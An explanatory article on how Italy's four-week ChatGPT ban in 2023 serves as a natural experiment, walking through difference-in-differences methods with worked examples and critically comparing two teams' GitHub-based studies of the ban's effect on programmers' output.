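# Regional AI bans as natural experiments: what difference-in-differences can show about a deployed model's effects

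## Why study a place that loses access to an AI model?

For four weeks in the spring of 2023, people in Italy could not use OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, while people in France, Austria and Spain could. Comparing places with and without access can help show how an AI model affects the people who use it. If the amount of code Italian programmers produced changed and the amount produced in nearby countries did not, losing the chatbot is a plausible cause. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. They measure the change over time in the place with the ban and subtract the change over the same period in places without one. Two research teams have applied it to Italy using records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and reached opposite conclusions about less experienced programmers.

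### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante Privacy, issued the order after a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations on 20 March 2023. The authority's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), a later decision on the case, records that OpenAI confirmed the bug and said other users might also have seen names, email addresses and the last four digits of subscribers' credit cards. The authority opened an inquiry, and on 30 March its president signed the urgent order, which told OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order became public the next day, Friday 31 March.

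*The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the regulator's grounds, which all concerned data protection, including the protection of children. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, and it had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT sometimes made false statements about people. OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms set a minimum of 13. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and it amounted to a ban because a company can hardly run a chatbot for Italians without processing their data. OpenAI announced that same Friday that it had disabled ChatGPT for users in Italy (Meyer, 2023, *Italy bans ChatGPT until OpenAI makes the hit A.I. respect Europe's privacy*).

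Access was restored in a more orderly way than it was cut off. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, seven of them due by 30 April, and promised to suspend the ban once OpenAI had met those seven. The seven included a public notice about training data, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check. OpenAI wrote to the authority on 28 April to say that it had complied, and ChatGPT was available in Italy again that day, according to Chan's *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands* (2023). The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, and a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026, as PPC Land (2026) reported, but neither decision changes the dates on which Italians lost and regained access.

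Users in Italy lost the ChatGPT website, both the free version, which ran on GPT-3.5, and the paid version, which ran on GPT-4. Other routes to the same technology stayed open. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *ChatGPT disabled for users in Italy*, people wrote that Microsoft's Bing search engine still worked, and so did OpenAI's API, which lets other software use its models. The ban therefore removed one product, and researchers have to establish separately how much help programmers lost.

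Researchers value this ban mostly for how it began. Meyer notes that European privacy regulators rarely impose a ban when they open an investigation. Normally, months of inquiry and press coverage would have come first. Italian programmers could have used that time to save answers or switch to another tool, and the ban would already have affected the "before" period. The reason for the ban matters just as much. If the authority had acted because Italian software was getting worse, a researcher who saw it keep getting worse in April would mistake the cause of the ban for its effect. The authority instead acted over a leaked list of chat titles, which has no such link to how much code Italians write.

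The days around 28 April, when the ban ended, provide weaker evidence than the first days after 31 March because the end of the ban was much less of a surprise. From 11 April, anyone who followed the news knew that ChatGPT might return by the end of the month, so a programmer could put off an awkward task until then.

### What tests before release leave out

Safety evaluators judge what an AI model may do to people. They may work for the company that built it, a government institute or an outside group. Much of their work happens before release, when they ask the model questions and score its answers, or try to provoke dangerous ones. These tests are good at showing what a model can produce, but much weaker at showing what happens once people use it.

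*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), one of the two studies of Italian programmers, cites an experiment by Kabir and colleagues on ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions. Of those answers, 52% were wrong, and people who read the wrong ones missed the errors 39% of the time, so about one answer in five (52% × 39%) was both wrong and accepted.

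That fifth does not necessarily apply to the software programmers actually write. Programmers at work choose which questions to ask, and after a few weeks may ask only the kind that ChatGPT handles well. Bad code often fails to run, which exposes the error, and a colleague may catch what the author missed. But a tired programmer close to a deadline may check less carefully than someone in a study. The damage in real use could therefore be smaller or larger than one in five. Scoring another thousand answers would not show which, because it would not measure what programmers do with the answers.

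Randomised trials get closer to measuring a model's effects because researchers give the model to a randomly chosen half of the volunteers, which makes the two halves alike on average. But the researchers usually also choose the task and its length, and some of the volunteers would never have used the model on their own. An evaluator would still want to know how the model affects people who took it up for their own reasons and had already learned when to trust it. Italy had such users by the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch. Kreitmeir and Raschky point to Italian developers who complained online that the ban had taken away a tool they relied on every day.

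### Two comparisons that mislead

The easiest way to measure a chatbot's effect, comparing people who use it with people who don't, gives the wrong answer. So does comparing Italy in the week before the ban with Italy in the week after. A small invented example shows how large the errors can be.

Suppose that four in a group of ten Italian programmers use the chatbot, and that it lets each of the four finish two extra tasks a week. Suppose also that the ban takes effect in the week before Easter, when everybody finishes one task fewer than usual.

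| Tasks finished per person | Week before the ban | First week of the ban | That same week, had there been no ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 4 chatbot users | 15 | 12 | 14 |
| Each of the 6 non-users | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Average of all 10 | 10.8 | 9.0 | 9.8 |

In the week before the ban, users finish seven more tasks than non-users, but only two of the seven come from the chatbot. The other five come from differences that were already there, because the programmers who took it up were keener or had more code to write. This is self-selection. People choose whether to use the chatbot, and whatever leads them to that choice also affects their work. The bias can also run the other way. If struggling programmers were the first to adopt the chatbot, a helpful tool would look harmful. Researchers can try to correct for this by matching users with non-users of the same age and experience, but the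 data seldom include people's reasons for picking up a new tool.

Comparing all ten programmers with themselves a week earlier avoids this problem, because the same people are on both sides of the comparison. Their average falls by 1.8 tasks, from 10.8 to 9.0, but Easter accounts for more than half of that drop. The holiday was just as close in the real Italy of 2023. Good Friday fell on 7 April, one week after the announcement, so Kreitmeir and Raschky end their main study period on the Thursday before it. They also note that two rival chatbots, Claude and Bard, had launched only weeks before the ban. A before-and-after comparison would attribute any effects of Easter and these launches to the ban.

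The correct comparison is with the 9.8 in the last column, the average the ten programmers would have reached in the same week if they still had the chatbot. This is called the counterfactual. We can write it down in an invented table, but nobody can observe it in a real ban, because we can't see Italy with and without the ban at the same time. Every study of a ban is an attempt to estimate this number.

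### What a natural experiment adds

Researchers can use neighbouring countries to estimate what would have happened without the ban. A natural experiment is an event outside the researchers' control that takes something away from one group of people but not another, for reasons unconnected with the outcome under study. The people who lost access are the treated group (the "treatment" is the loss), and the people elsewhere with whom researchers compare them are the control group. If French programmers also finished one task fewer in the week before Easter, that is a reason to think the Italians' output would have fallen from 10.8 tasks to 9.8 anyway, and that the ban accounts for the remaining drop of 0.8.

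Self-selection is much less of a problem in this comparison because the ban applied to everyone in Italy, whether they were keen to use the model or reluctant. But Italy was not selected at random, and it is a single country with its own holidays and software firms. Kreitmeir and Raschky compare it with Austria, France and Spain because all three belong to the European Union and share a land or sea border with Italy, but they concede that objective grounds for such a choice are hard to find.

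The 0.8 is the average effect on the treated, meaning the mean effect of the ban on everyone in the banned place, whether or not they used the chatbot. Each of the four users lost two tasks and each of the six non-users lost none, so the average loss over all ten is 0.8. An evaluator who took this for the effect on a typical user would understate that effect by more than half. To work back from 0.8 to the loss of two tasks per user, the evaluator has to know that four in ten people used the chatbot and be sure that the ban didn't affect the other six.

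### What GitHub records

To study a ban this way, researchers need a daily record of people's work that covers both sides of the border and that nobody set up with the ban in mind. GitHub comes close to providing this for programmers. It stores each project in a repository, a shared folder that keeps every past version of every file. GitHub also records the time of each action and the account behind it, and anyone can download this log for public repositories.

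One example covers most of the vocabulary. Somebody notices that a weather app shows the wrong temperature and opens an issue, which is a note describing a problem or a request. Another programmer writes a fix and saves it as one or more commits, each a recorded set of changes to the files. They then open a pull request, a proposal that the project adopt the changes. The project's owner reads it and either rejects it or merges it, which makes the new code part of the project. Finally, someone closes the issue.

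Kreitmeir and Raschky use these events to measure work. Their main measure of output is the sum of commits, closed issues, closed pull requests and releases (published versions of a program). They measure quality as the share of closed pull requests that were merged. Because most people do nothing on GitHub on most days, the researchers reduce each count to whether an account recorded any output that day. Their sample covers more than 36,000 accounts in the four countries, and these accounts recorded output on about 23% of the working days studied.

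These measures are rough. A commit may contain one corrected comma or a month's work, and a programmer working alone can merge their own pull request, which is weak evidence of its quality. Work in private repositories does not appear. The country comes from the location on the user's profile, so an Italian who moved to Berlin and never updated it counts as treated. The largest problem for an evaluator is that GitHub does not record who used ChatGPT. Researchers can compare accounts in Italy with accounts elsewhere, but they cannot pick out the four in ten who used it, so any effect they find is an average that includes both people who lost a tool they used daily and people who had never used it.

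Suppose the Italian records changed in April 2023 and the neighbours' records did not. To conclude that the model caused the change, an evaluator has to assume that nothing else peculiar to Italy happened in the same days and that the programmers really went without the chatbot, though some may have tried to get around the block. The evaluator also has to assume that taking a tool away shows what it did while people had it. Someone who has relied on a calculator for months may do worse without it than someone who never owned one, partly because of habit. An evaluator has to settle which conclusions about a model the records can support, given these assumptions, before treating Italy's ban, or any later one, as evidence.

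## How does difference-in-differences turn a ban into an estimate?

The calculation needs only four averages. In the invented example below, programmers in Italy lose ChatGPT and programmers in France keep it.

| Commits per person per week | Before the ban | During the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 10 | 9 | −1.0 |
| France | 8 | 8.4 | +0.4 |
| Italy minus France | 2 | 0.6 | −1.4 |

Italian output falls from 10 to 9 commits a week and French output rises by 0.4, so the estimated effect of the ban is −1 − 0.4 = −1.4 commits a week. This is larger than the drop in Italy because the estimate assumes that Italian output would also have risen by 0.4 without the ban, reaching a counterfactual level of 10.4. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. It requires that average output in both countries would have changed by the same amount without the ban, but not that Italians and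 the French write the same amount of code.

### What the estimate contains

A little algebra shows what happens when that assumption fails. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, a guide for researchers who use the method, start by giving everyone two possible outcomes. Write Y₂(1) for the commits a programmer makes in the ban weeks if the ban is in force, and Y₂(0) for the commits the same programmer would make in those weeks without it. Y₁(0) is output in the weeks before. E[… | Italy] means the average over programmers in Italy. The average effect on the treated (ATT) is then

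ATT = E[Y₂(1) − Y₂(0) | Italy]

The data contain Y₂(1) for Italians but Y₂(0) only for the French, and the difference-in-differences (DiD) estimate combines them:

DiD = E[Y₂(1) − Y₁(0) | Italy] − E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | France]

Now subtract the Italian counterfactual, E[Y₂(0) | Italy], and add it back. Regrouping the terms gives

DiD = ATT + ( E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | Italy] − E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | France] )

The part in brackets is the difference in untreated trends, meaning how much more or less Italian output would have changed than French output without the ban. Under parallel trends it is zero and the estimate equals the ATT. Otherwise the estimate is off by the full difference. Suppose a large Italian employer shut down that month, and Italian output would have fallen from 10 to 9.5 even with the chatbot. Then the ban reduced output by only 0.5 commits. The bracket is −0.5 − 0.4 = −0.9, and the total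 is still −1.4. The four averages are the same as they would be if the ban had caused the full 1.4-commit reduction.

The notation contains two further assumptions. Writing Y₁(0) for Italians assumes that the ban did not change their behaviour before it began, which Baker and colleagues call "no anticipation". If Italians had expected the ban and done extra work with the chatbot beforehand, raising their earlier average to 10.5, the estimate would have been −1.9. If people do react early, the treatment starts on the day of the announcement. Writing Y₂(0) for the French assumes that Italy's ban did not affect work in France.

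### The same answer from a regression

Real studies have thousands of users and many weeks, so researchers usually fit a regression:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + βDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here Yᵢₜ is the output of user i in week t, αᵢ is a constant for each user across all weeks, and γₜ is a constant for each week across all users. Dᵢₜ equals 1 for users in Italy during the ban and 0 otherwise. β is the estimate of the ban's effect, and εᵢₜ is the variation left unexplained by the other terms. Economists call this two-way fixed effects (TWFE), after the two sets of constants.

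With two countries and two periods, we can solve it by hand. We give each country a single constant and set the constant for the "before" period to zero. France's constant is then 8, and the constant for the ban period is 0.4, which brings France to 8.4. Italy's constant is 10, so during the ban 10 + 0.4 + β = 9, which gives β = −1.4, as in the table. If every user appears in both periods, a separate constant for each user gives the same β.

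Baker and colleagues use real data from the United States to show that the four averages and the regression give the same estimate. In 2014, some states extended Medicaid, a public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They compare 978 counties in those states with 1,222 counties in states that had not extended it by 2019. With counties weighted by population, both methods give 2.6 fewer deaths per 100,000 adults. With every county counted equally, both give 0.1 more. Both estimates are valid, but the weighted one is the effect for the average adult and the unweighted one is the effect for the average county, so a researcher has to decide which effect to estimate before running the analysis.

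Kreitmeir and Raschky use a daily version of this regression, with a constant for each user and each date. Because their outcome is a daily yes or no, β is a change in probability. A β of 0.01 would mean one more active account in every hundred. They also give the Italian and control groups separate linear trends. This replaces the parallel-trends assumption with the assumption that any gap opening between the groups would have kept growing at a constant rate without the ban. Eight working days is a short period for estimating a trend, but they report that dropping the trends barely changes their results.

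### What the constants remove and what they leave

User constants remove the effects of anything about a person that stays fixed during the study, such as talent, years of experience, or a habit of making many small commits. Week constants remove the effects of anything that shifts everyone's output by the same amount in a given week, such as a GitHub outage or the end of a business quarter.

Difference-in-differences cannot separate the ban's effect from that of another shock that hits only Italy at the same time. Suppose a national strike fell in the ban weeks. It would affect the same users and weeks as the ban, those for which D equals 1. A researcher could add a constant for "Italy in April" to absorb the strike's effect, but it would absorb the ban's effect too. Collecting data on more users would only make the estimate of their combined effect more precise.

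The constants also don't account for differences in how fast people's output changes. Beginners may produce more each week as they learn. If Italy had a larger share of beginners than France, its average output would rise faster even without a ban.

Researchers can correct for a local shock if they know when it happened and can measure what similar events do at other times or in other places. This is easy for public holidays. Tuesday 25 April 2023, in the last week of the ban, was a holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), the other study of Italian programmers, compares Italy with France and Portugal and controls for the number of working days in each country each week. One extra working day is associated with 6.9% more output. Losing one would cut a week's output by about 6.5%, roughly as much as the 6.4% drop the paper attributes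 to the ban. Averaged over four weeks, the drop from a holiday left out of the analysis would be only about 1.6%, but a local event that nobody thought to include could easily have a bigger effect.

### Following the effect week by week

A single β hides how the effect develops. Programmers might struggle for a few days and then find another tool, or they might cope at first and fall behind later. An event study gives each week its own coefficient, except for one reference week, usually the last before the ban. Each coefficient is a small two-by-two comparison:

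βₖ = (Italy in week k − Italy in the reference week) − (France in week k − France in the reference week)

Weeks before the ban get coefficients as well, and researchers use those to judge whether the countries were already drifting apart.

Baker and colleagues show that the single β equals the average of the coefficients after the ban minus the average of those before it, counting the reference week as zero. It can therefore differ from the average after the ban alone. In the Medicaid data, the yearly coefficients after the expansion average −0.70 deaths per 100,000, while the single coefficient is −2.53. They differ because the event study measures every year against one reference year, while the single coefficient uses the average of the five years before the expansion as its baseline. Most of the −2.53 comes from those five years, whose coefficients were mostly positive.

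### When the ban ends

Italy's ban lasted four weeks, so a longer study needs a second coefficient:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + β₁(Italy during the ban) + β₂(Italy after the ban) + εᵢₜ

Both coefficients use the period before the ban as their baseline. Suppose that in the weeks after the ban ends, Italians average 10.3 commits and the French 8.5. Then β₂ = (10.3 − 10) − (8.5 − 8) = −0.2, so the Italians are almost back to where they would have been without the ban. The gain from getting the chatbot back is the difference between the coefficients, −0.2 − (−1.4) = 1.2 commits.

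Confusing β₂ with that gain can lead to odd claims. Bonabi and colleagues find that "knowledge sharing" in Italy (reviewing other people's code, reporting issues and joining discussions) was 9.6% higher after the ban than before it, relative to the control countries. Their summary presents this as a benefit of access to ChatGPT, but Italians had access in both periods. During the ban, knowledge sharing was 2.8% lower, a drop too small to distinguish from no change. If access alone explained these differences, restoring it should have returned knowledge sharing to its old level. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that the returning tool freed up time for helping others, but it had presumably done so before the ban too. The increase could also reflect a backlog of postponed reviews or something else that happened in Italy in May.

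Dropping β₂ and treating the weeks after the ban as ordinary weeks assumes that the ban left no after-effects ("no carryover"). In the example, with periods of equal length, Italy's normal lead over France would become the average of 2 and 1.8, and the estimated effect of the ban would shrink from −1.4 to −1.3. *Supplemental Appendix for Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) describes how to avoid this assumption by treating "no ban, ban, no ban" as one whole sequence and comparing it, period by period, with never having had a ban, which lets researchers measure any after-effects.

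### Counts and percentages

Taking 1.4 commits away from everybody makes little sense when some people make one commit a week and others make a hundred. Output on GitHub is about that uneven. Bonabi and colleagues measure productivity as the sum of new repositories, commits and pull requests. Their Italian users averaged 5.9 of these a week, with a standard deviation of 17. For counts like these, researchers often use a Poisson regression, which works in proportions:

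expected count = exp(αᵢ + γₜ + βDᵢₜ)

The exponential turns sums into products, so each term multiplies the expected count. The multiplier for the ban, exp(β), is the incidence rate ratio (IRR), and a value of 1 means no effect. In the first table, Italian output changed by a factor of 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9 and French output by a factor of 8.4 ÷ 8 = 1.05. The IRR is 0.9 ÷ 1.05 = 0.857, or 14.3% fewer commits than if Italian output had grown by the same factor as French output.

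Parallel trends now means that both countries would have changed by the same percentage. The Italian counterfactual becomes 10 × 1.05 = 10.5, instead of 10.4. The difference is small here, but it would be larger if the two countries started far apart. With Italy starting at 40 commits and France still going from 8 to 8.4, the counterfactual is 40.4 if both countries change by the same amount and 42 if they change by the same percentage. Both assumptions can be true only in special cases, so a researcher should have a reason for choosing amounts or percentages.

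Bonabi and colleagues report an incidence rate ratio (IRR) of 0.936 for productivity during the ban, which means 936 actions for every 1,000 expected. They also describe this as access to ChatGPT raising productivity by 6.4%. But going from 936 back to 1,000 is a rise of 6.8%, because the rise is measured from the lower number. The error is small here but grows with the size of the effect. For example, it takes a 100% gain to reverse a 50% loss.

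The choice of baseline matters more. In their event study, the four ban weeks have IRRs of 0.921, 0.971, 0.993 and 0.926 relative to the last week before the ban, an average of 0.953, or a 4.7% drop. The headline drop is 6.4% because the single coefficient compares the ban weeks with all eight earlier weeks, which average 1.018 on the same scale (0.953 ÷ 1.018 = 0.936). So about a quarter of the headline drop comes from Italy doing relatively well earlier, mostly in the first half of February. An eight-week baseline is less noisy than a one-week baseline, but the size of the estimated effect depends on which is used.

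Poisson regression also gives heavy users more influence. If one Italian goes from 100 commits a week to 80, ten others stay at 2, and nothing changes in France, total Italian output falls from 120 to 100 and the IRR is 0.83, even though only one of the eleven people did less. Kreitmeir and Raschky's yes-or-no measure would show no change, provided the heavy user still committed something every day. The two Italian studies therefore measure different effects, even before they divide users by experience. The Poisson estimate is closer to the effect on the total amount of work, and the yes-or-no estimate is closer to the effect on how many people were working.

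### When places ban at different times

All of this relies on Italy's ban having a single start date. If several jurisdictions banned the same chatbot in different weeks, two-way fixed effects (TWFE) could give a badly wrong estimate, even if parallel trends held perfectly. Suppose three places would each make 10 commits per person every week without a ban, and a ban lowers that number by 1 in its first week, 2 in its second and 3 in its third, perhaps because people gradually run out of saved answers.

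| Commits per person | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place A, bans in week 2 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Place B, bans in week 3 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Place C, bans in week 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The average loss across the six cells with a ban in force is 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7 commits, but the two-way fixed effects (TWFE) estimate is 0.5.

The trouble comes from using places that already have a ban as controls. Between weeks 2 and 3, B's output falls by 1 because its ban begins. A's output also falls by 1, because its loss is still growing. Subtracting A's change from B's gives zero, as if B's ban had done nothing. Comparing B with C, which has no ban yet, gives the correct loss of 1. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2023) calls comparisons like B with C "clean" and those like B with A "forbidden". In 2021 Andrew Goodman-Bacon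 showed that TWFE is a weighted average of all such two-by-two comparisons, both clean and forbidden.

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2018), in *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects*, worked out how much weight each effect receives. When the places are the same size, the weight on a cell is proportional to

1 − (share of weeks that place has a ban) − (share of places with a ban that week) + (share of all cells with a ban)

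For A in week 4 this is 1 − 3/4 − 1 + 1/2 = −1/4. Dividing by the total over the six cells, 5/6, gives a weight of −0.3. The full set is:

| Weight on each effect | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place A | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Place B | no ban yet | 0.4 | 0 |
| Place C | no ban yet | no ban yet | 0.3 |

A plain average would give each cell a weight of one sixth. TWFE instead gives A's loss in week 4 a negative weight, so a larger loss makes the ban look milder. If that loss were 6 commits instead of 3, the TWFE estimate would be +0.4, implying that the bans raised output when they actually reduced it everywhere.

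Researchers can check for this before trusting a result. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille divide the size of the estimate by the standard deviation of the weights, after scaling the weights to average 1. This gives the smallest standard deviation of the effects at which the true average could have the opposite sign to the estimate. In the example, it is 0.5 ÷ 1.61, or about 0.31 commits. The effects actually have a standard deviation of 0.75, so the estimate can't be trusted.

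Negative weights are common enough to look for. *Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects* (2021) uses a study of countries that abolished primary school fees as an illustration, and about 26% of the treated observations in that study had negative weights. A simple test is to drop the last periods and see whether the estimate changes. Without week 4, the weights in the example are 0.5 and 0 for A and 0.5 for B. None is negative, but dropping that week also removes the evidence on how losses build up.

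The problem doesn't arise when there is only one ban date. Let p be the share of weeks with a ban in Italy and q the share of users who are Italian. If every user appears in every week, the formula gives 1 − p − q + pq, or (1 − p)(1 − q), for each Italian user in each ban week. This value is positive and the same in every case, so every effect counts equally, even if effects vary from week to week. France never has a ban, so Italian users are never compared with users who are under a ban themselves.

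For staggered bans, Baker and colleagues advise against TWFE and recommend building the estimate from clean comparisons. Callaway and Sant'Anna's 2021 method does this by estimating a separate effect for each week and each group of places with the same ban date. It measures the change since the last week before the group's ban and compares it with the change over the same period in places without a ban. The researcher then averages these effects with sensible weights, such as the number of people in each group. In the example, the method correctly finds losses of 1 and 2 for A in weeks 2 and 3, and a loss of 1 for B in week 3. It gives no estimate for week 4, when every place has a ban and no controls remain. Adding a fourth place that never bans the chatbot would let it recover all six losses.

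Another remedy, which economists call imputation, is to fit the user and week constants using only observations without a ban. Those constants then predict what each user would have done in the ban weeks if there had been no ban, and the estimate is the average gap between the predictions and what happened.

Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to rerun 1,430 regressions with staggered dates from 116 economics papers and check how often the choice of method changes the result. Switching from TWFE to a method like Callaway and Sant'Anna's flipped the sign of the estimate in 14.9% of comparisons, and switching to imputation flipped it in 12.0%. Many of those estimates were close to zero or very uncertain. The sign flipped and the two estimates differed by a statistically significant amount in 3.9% and 2.8% of comparisons, respectively. Standard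 errors were also larger with the newer methods, on average by 40% for the first and 9% for imputation. Hull concludes that negative weights may be a less serious problem in practice than in theory.

That is reassuring about economics papers, but probably less so about AI bans. The damage from negative weights depends on effects changing over time, and the effect of losing a chatbot could change within days as people find substitutes. A wave of bans might also leave few places without one. Hull found fewer sign flips under imputation when a larger share of units was never treated. An evaluator who expects several bans should therefore keep collecting data from places that are unlikely to impose one.

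## What did Italy's ban show about programmers' work?

Three analyses by two teams disagree about how Italy's ban affected the output of programmers as a whole, even though the ban had a single start date. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported within three weeks of the ban that Italian output had fallen by about 50% for two working days and then recovered. In June 2024 they replaced that paper with a larger study, which found no significant change in overall output. A year later Bonabi and colleagues found a drop of 6.4% across the four weeks of the ban.

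| | 2023 paper | 2024 paper | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub accounts | 8,193 | 36,358 | 88,022 before matching |
| Italy compared with | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | 2 working days before, 2 after | 4 working days before, 4 after | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after |
| Main measure | Did the account publish a release that day? | Did the account record any output that day? | New repositories, commits and pull requests per week |
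| Main estimate | 50% fewer | 2.7% more, not significant | 6.4% fewer |

### The 50% drop

The 50% drop was in releases. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) preferred releases to commits because a programmer normally has to write and debug code before releasing it. They had hourly data but estimated the effect by day, comparing Monday 27 and Tuesday 28 March with the Monday and Tuesday after the ban. Among accounts that listed a company or other organisation on their profile, the chance of a release on a given day was about 2.4%. The ban lowered it by 1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.5.

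The headline drop is large in percentage terms but represents very few releases. About 960 of the Italian accounts listed an organisation. At a rate of 2.4% a day, they would have published releases on about 46 occasions over the two days, so the drop amounts to about 23 missing releases. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 9% drop to a 91% drop.

No other measure confirmed this result. For the same accounts, a broad count of output fell by less than one standard error, and the total number of GitHub events rose slightly. Accounts without an organisation showed no significant change on any measure, including releases. Only one of the 16 main estimates (four measures, two groups of accounts and two periods) is significant at the 5% level. If the ban had no effect, chance would produce 0.8 such results on average.

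The drop in releases could still be real. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that people spent those two days looking for ways around the block. A team that had planned to use ChatGPT for the last fixes might also have postponed its release for a few days. But postponed releases should produce a surplus later, and the estimate for the following working days is close to zero.

### No overall change in a larger sample

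In their 2024 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that the ban raised the share of accounts with any output on a given day by 0.62 percentage points (standard error 0.76). That is a 2.7% rise relative to the average of 23.1%, with a 95% interval from a 3.8% fall to a 9.1% rise. This interval excludes a large fall in the number of people producing something, but not a small one. The broad measures in the 2023 paper had also shown no significant change, so the 2024 result is less of a reversal than it seems.

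The ban did seem to reduce one kind of work, closing issues. The chance that an account closed an issue on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.42%, a drop of nearly a third. Closing an issue often means fixing a bug, and a chatbot could plausibly help with that. However, the finding does not hold up well. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested many outcomes in several groups, and correcting for this raises the p-value (the probability of a result at least this large if the ban had no effect) to 0.083. When they drop the separate time trends for Italy and the control countries, the fall shrinks to 0.05 points and is indistinguishable from zero.

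Those trends matter for total output as well. Kreitmeir and Raschky describe their results as stable without them, but leaving them out nearly doubles the estimate for programmers as a whole, to +1.16 points (standard error 0.43), a significant increase of 5%. The estimate is this sensitive because a sudden jump and a steady drift look much alike over eight days. If the working days are numbered from 1 to 8, a step after day 4 has a correlation of 0.87 with a straight line, so a regression that contains both has little information to separate them. Neither version shows a fall in output.

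The average may hide opposite changes in different kinds of work. Kreitmeir and Raschky also followed 11,938 people in repositories that had contributors from both Italy and the control countries, comparing each person with themselves in the same repository. Their overall output did not change significantly. In the repositories of official Python packages, which are shared building blocks for other people's programs, the daily chance of output fell by 0.42 percentage points from an average of 0.78%, a drop of more than half. This is weak evidence, because the estimate is exactly two standard errors from zero and comes after many subgroup tests.

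### A 6.4% drop over four weeks

Bonabi and colleagues collected every account with a profile location in Italy, France or Portugal and some activity between 4 February and 26 May 2023. That gave them 21,151 Italian accounts, 53,918 French and 12,953 Portuguese. They then used matching to make the control group more similar to the Italian accounts. They estimated the probability that each account was Italian from its profile, past activity and programming languages, then compared Italian accounts with foreign ones that had almost the same probability.

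Matching brought the groups closer on most characteristics. It lowered the foreign control group's average from 0.29 pull requests a week to 0.22, close to the Italians' 0.21. But it slightly widened the gap in commits, which make up 90% of the productivity measure. Italians averaged 3.44 commits a week before the ban, while matching lowered the control group's average from 3.23 to 3.17. Difference-in-differences allows for a constant gap, but the matching does not prove that the two groups worked alike.

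The table gives incidence rate ratios (IRRs) for the ban weeks and the four weeks after, both relative to the period before the ban. The last column divides the second ratio by the first to show the change when access returned.

| Outcome | During the ban | After the ban | Change when access returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 0.936 | 0.993 | +6.1% |
| New repositories alone | 1.021 | 1.099 | +7.6% |
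| New programming languages | 0.916 | 1.013 | +10.6% |
| Knowledge sharing | 0.972 | 1.096 | +12.8% |

For an Italian account with the average of 5.9 actions a week, the fall in productivity is about one and a half fewer actions over the whole ban. The standard error of the ratio is 0.021, so the 95% interval runs from a 2% drop to a 10% drop if the usual assumptions about uncertainty hold.

The recovery after the ban is the best reason to connect the drop with ChatGPT. Productivity rose by 6.1% when access returned, close to the 6.8% needed to undo the loss. If Italian output had been in long-term decline for some other reason, it would not have recovered in May. A temporary local disturbance could still produce this pattern. For example, the holiday on Tuesday 25 April gave many Italians a reason to take the Monday off too, and a control for official working days does not capture that.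 Those extra days off might explain part of the large drop in the last week of the ban, but not the equally large drop in the first week.

The drop came from work within projects. The number of new repositories did not fall when Italians lost ChatGPT, although Bonabi and colleagues argue that a chatbot could make it easier to start a project.

The result for programming languages is less certain. For each new project, Bonabi and colleagues counted the languages that its owner had never used before. This number was 8.4% lower during the ban, but the drop was significant only at the 10% level, with a 95% interval from a 17% drop to a 1% rise. When they divided the languages into seven families, the only fall across all users that reached even the 10% level was in specialised languages such as Swift, which programmers use for Apple devices. Seven tests at that level would produce 0.7 false positives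 on average even if the ban had no effect.

Bonabi and colleagues call this measure "skill acquisition", but people can use a language without learning it. Someone who pastes in a script that ChatGPT wrote in an unfamiliar language adds that language to their record but may not understand the script. Without the chatbot, that person might stick to a language they know. The count would then fall during a ban even if nobody learned any less.

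### Why did knowledge sharing rise after the ban?

Knowledge sharing fell slightly during the ban, and a rise of about 2.9% would have reversed that fall. When access returned, it rose by 12.8%, to 9.6% above its level before the ban. Access to ChatGPT alone cannot explain this 9.6% difference, since Italians had access both before and after the ban.

Bonabi and colleagues' explanation is that the returning chatbot gave developers "released capacity" for helping others. This works only if ChatGPT saved Italians more time in May than it had in March. For that to explain the result, adoption would have to have grown more in Italy than in France and Portugal, where it was presumably growing too. This is possible, because news of the ban may have drawn some Italians to ChatGPT. Still, it is odd that productivity only returned to normal, with no visible gain from the saved time.

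A backlog of postponed reviews could explain less than a third of the rise, even if developers caught up on everything they had missed. Knowledge sharing was 2.8% below the expected level for four weeks, a total shortfall equal to 11% of a normal week. Afterwards it was 9.6% above the expected level for four weeks, a total excess equal to 38% of a normal week.

The timing also doesn't fit programmers clearing a backlog or suddenly having more time. In the four weeks after the ban ended, the incidence rate ratios for knowledge sharing, relative to the last week before the ban began, were 1.033, 1.058, 1.209 and 1.106. Only the third, for 13 to 19 May, is statistically significant, and that week began more than two weeks after ChatGPT came back.

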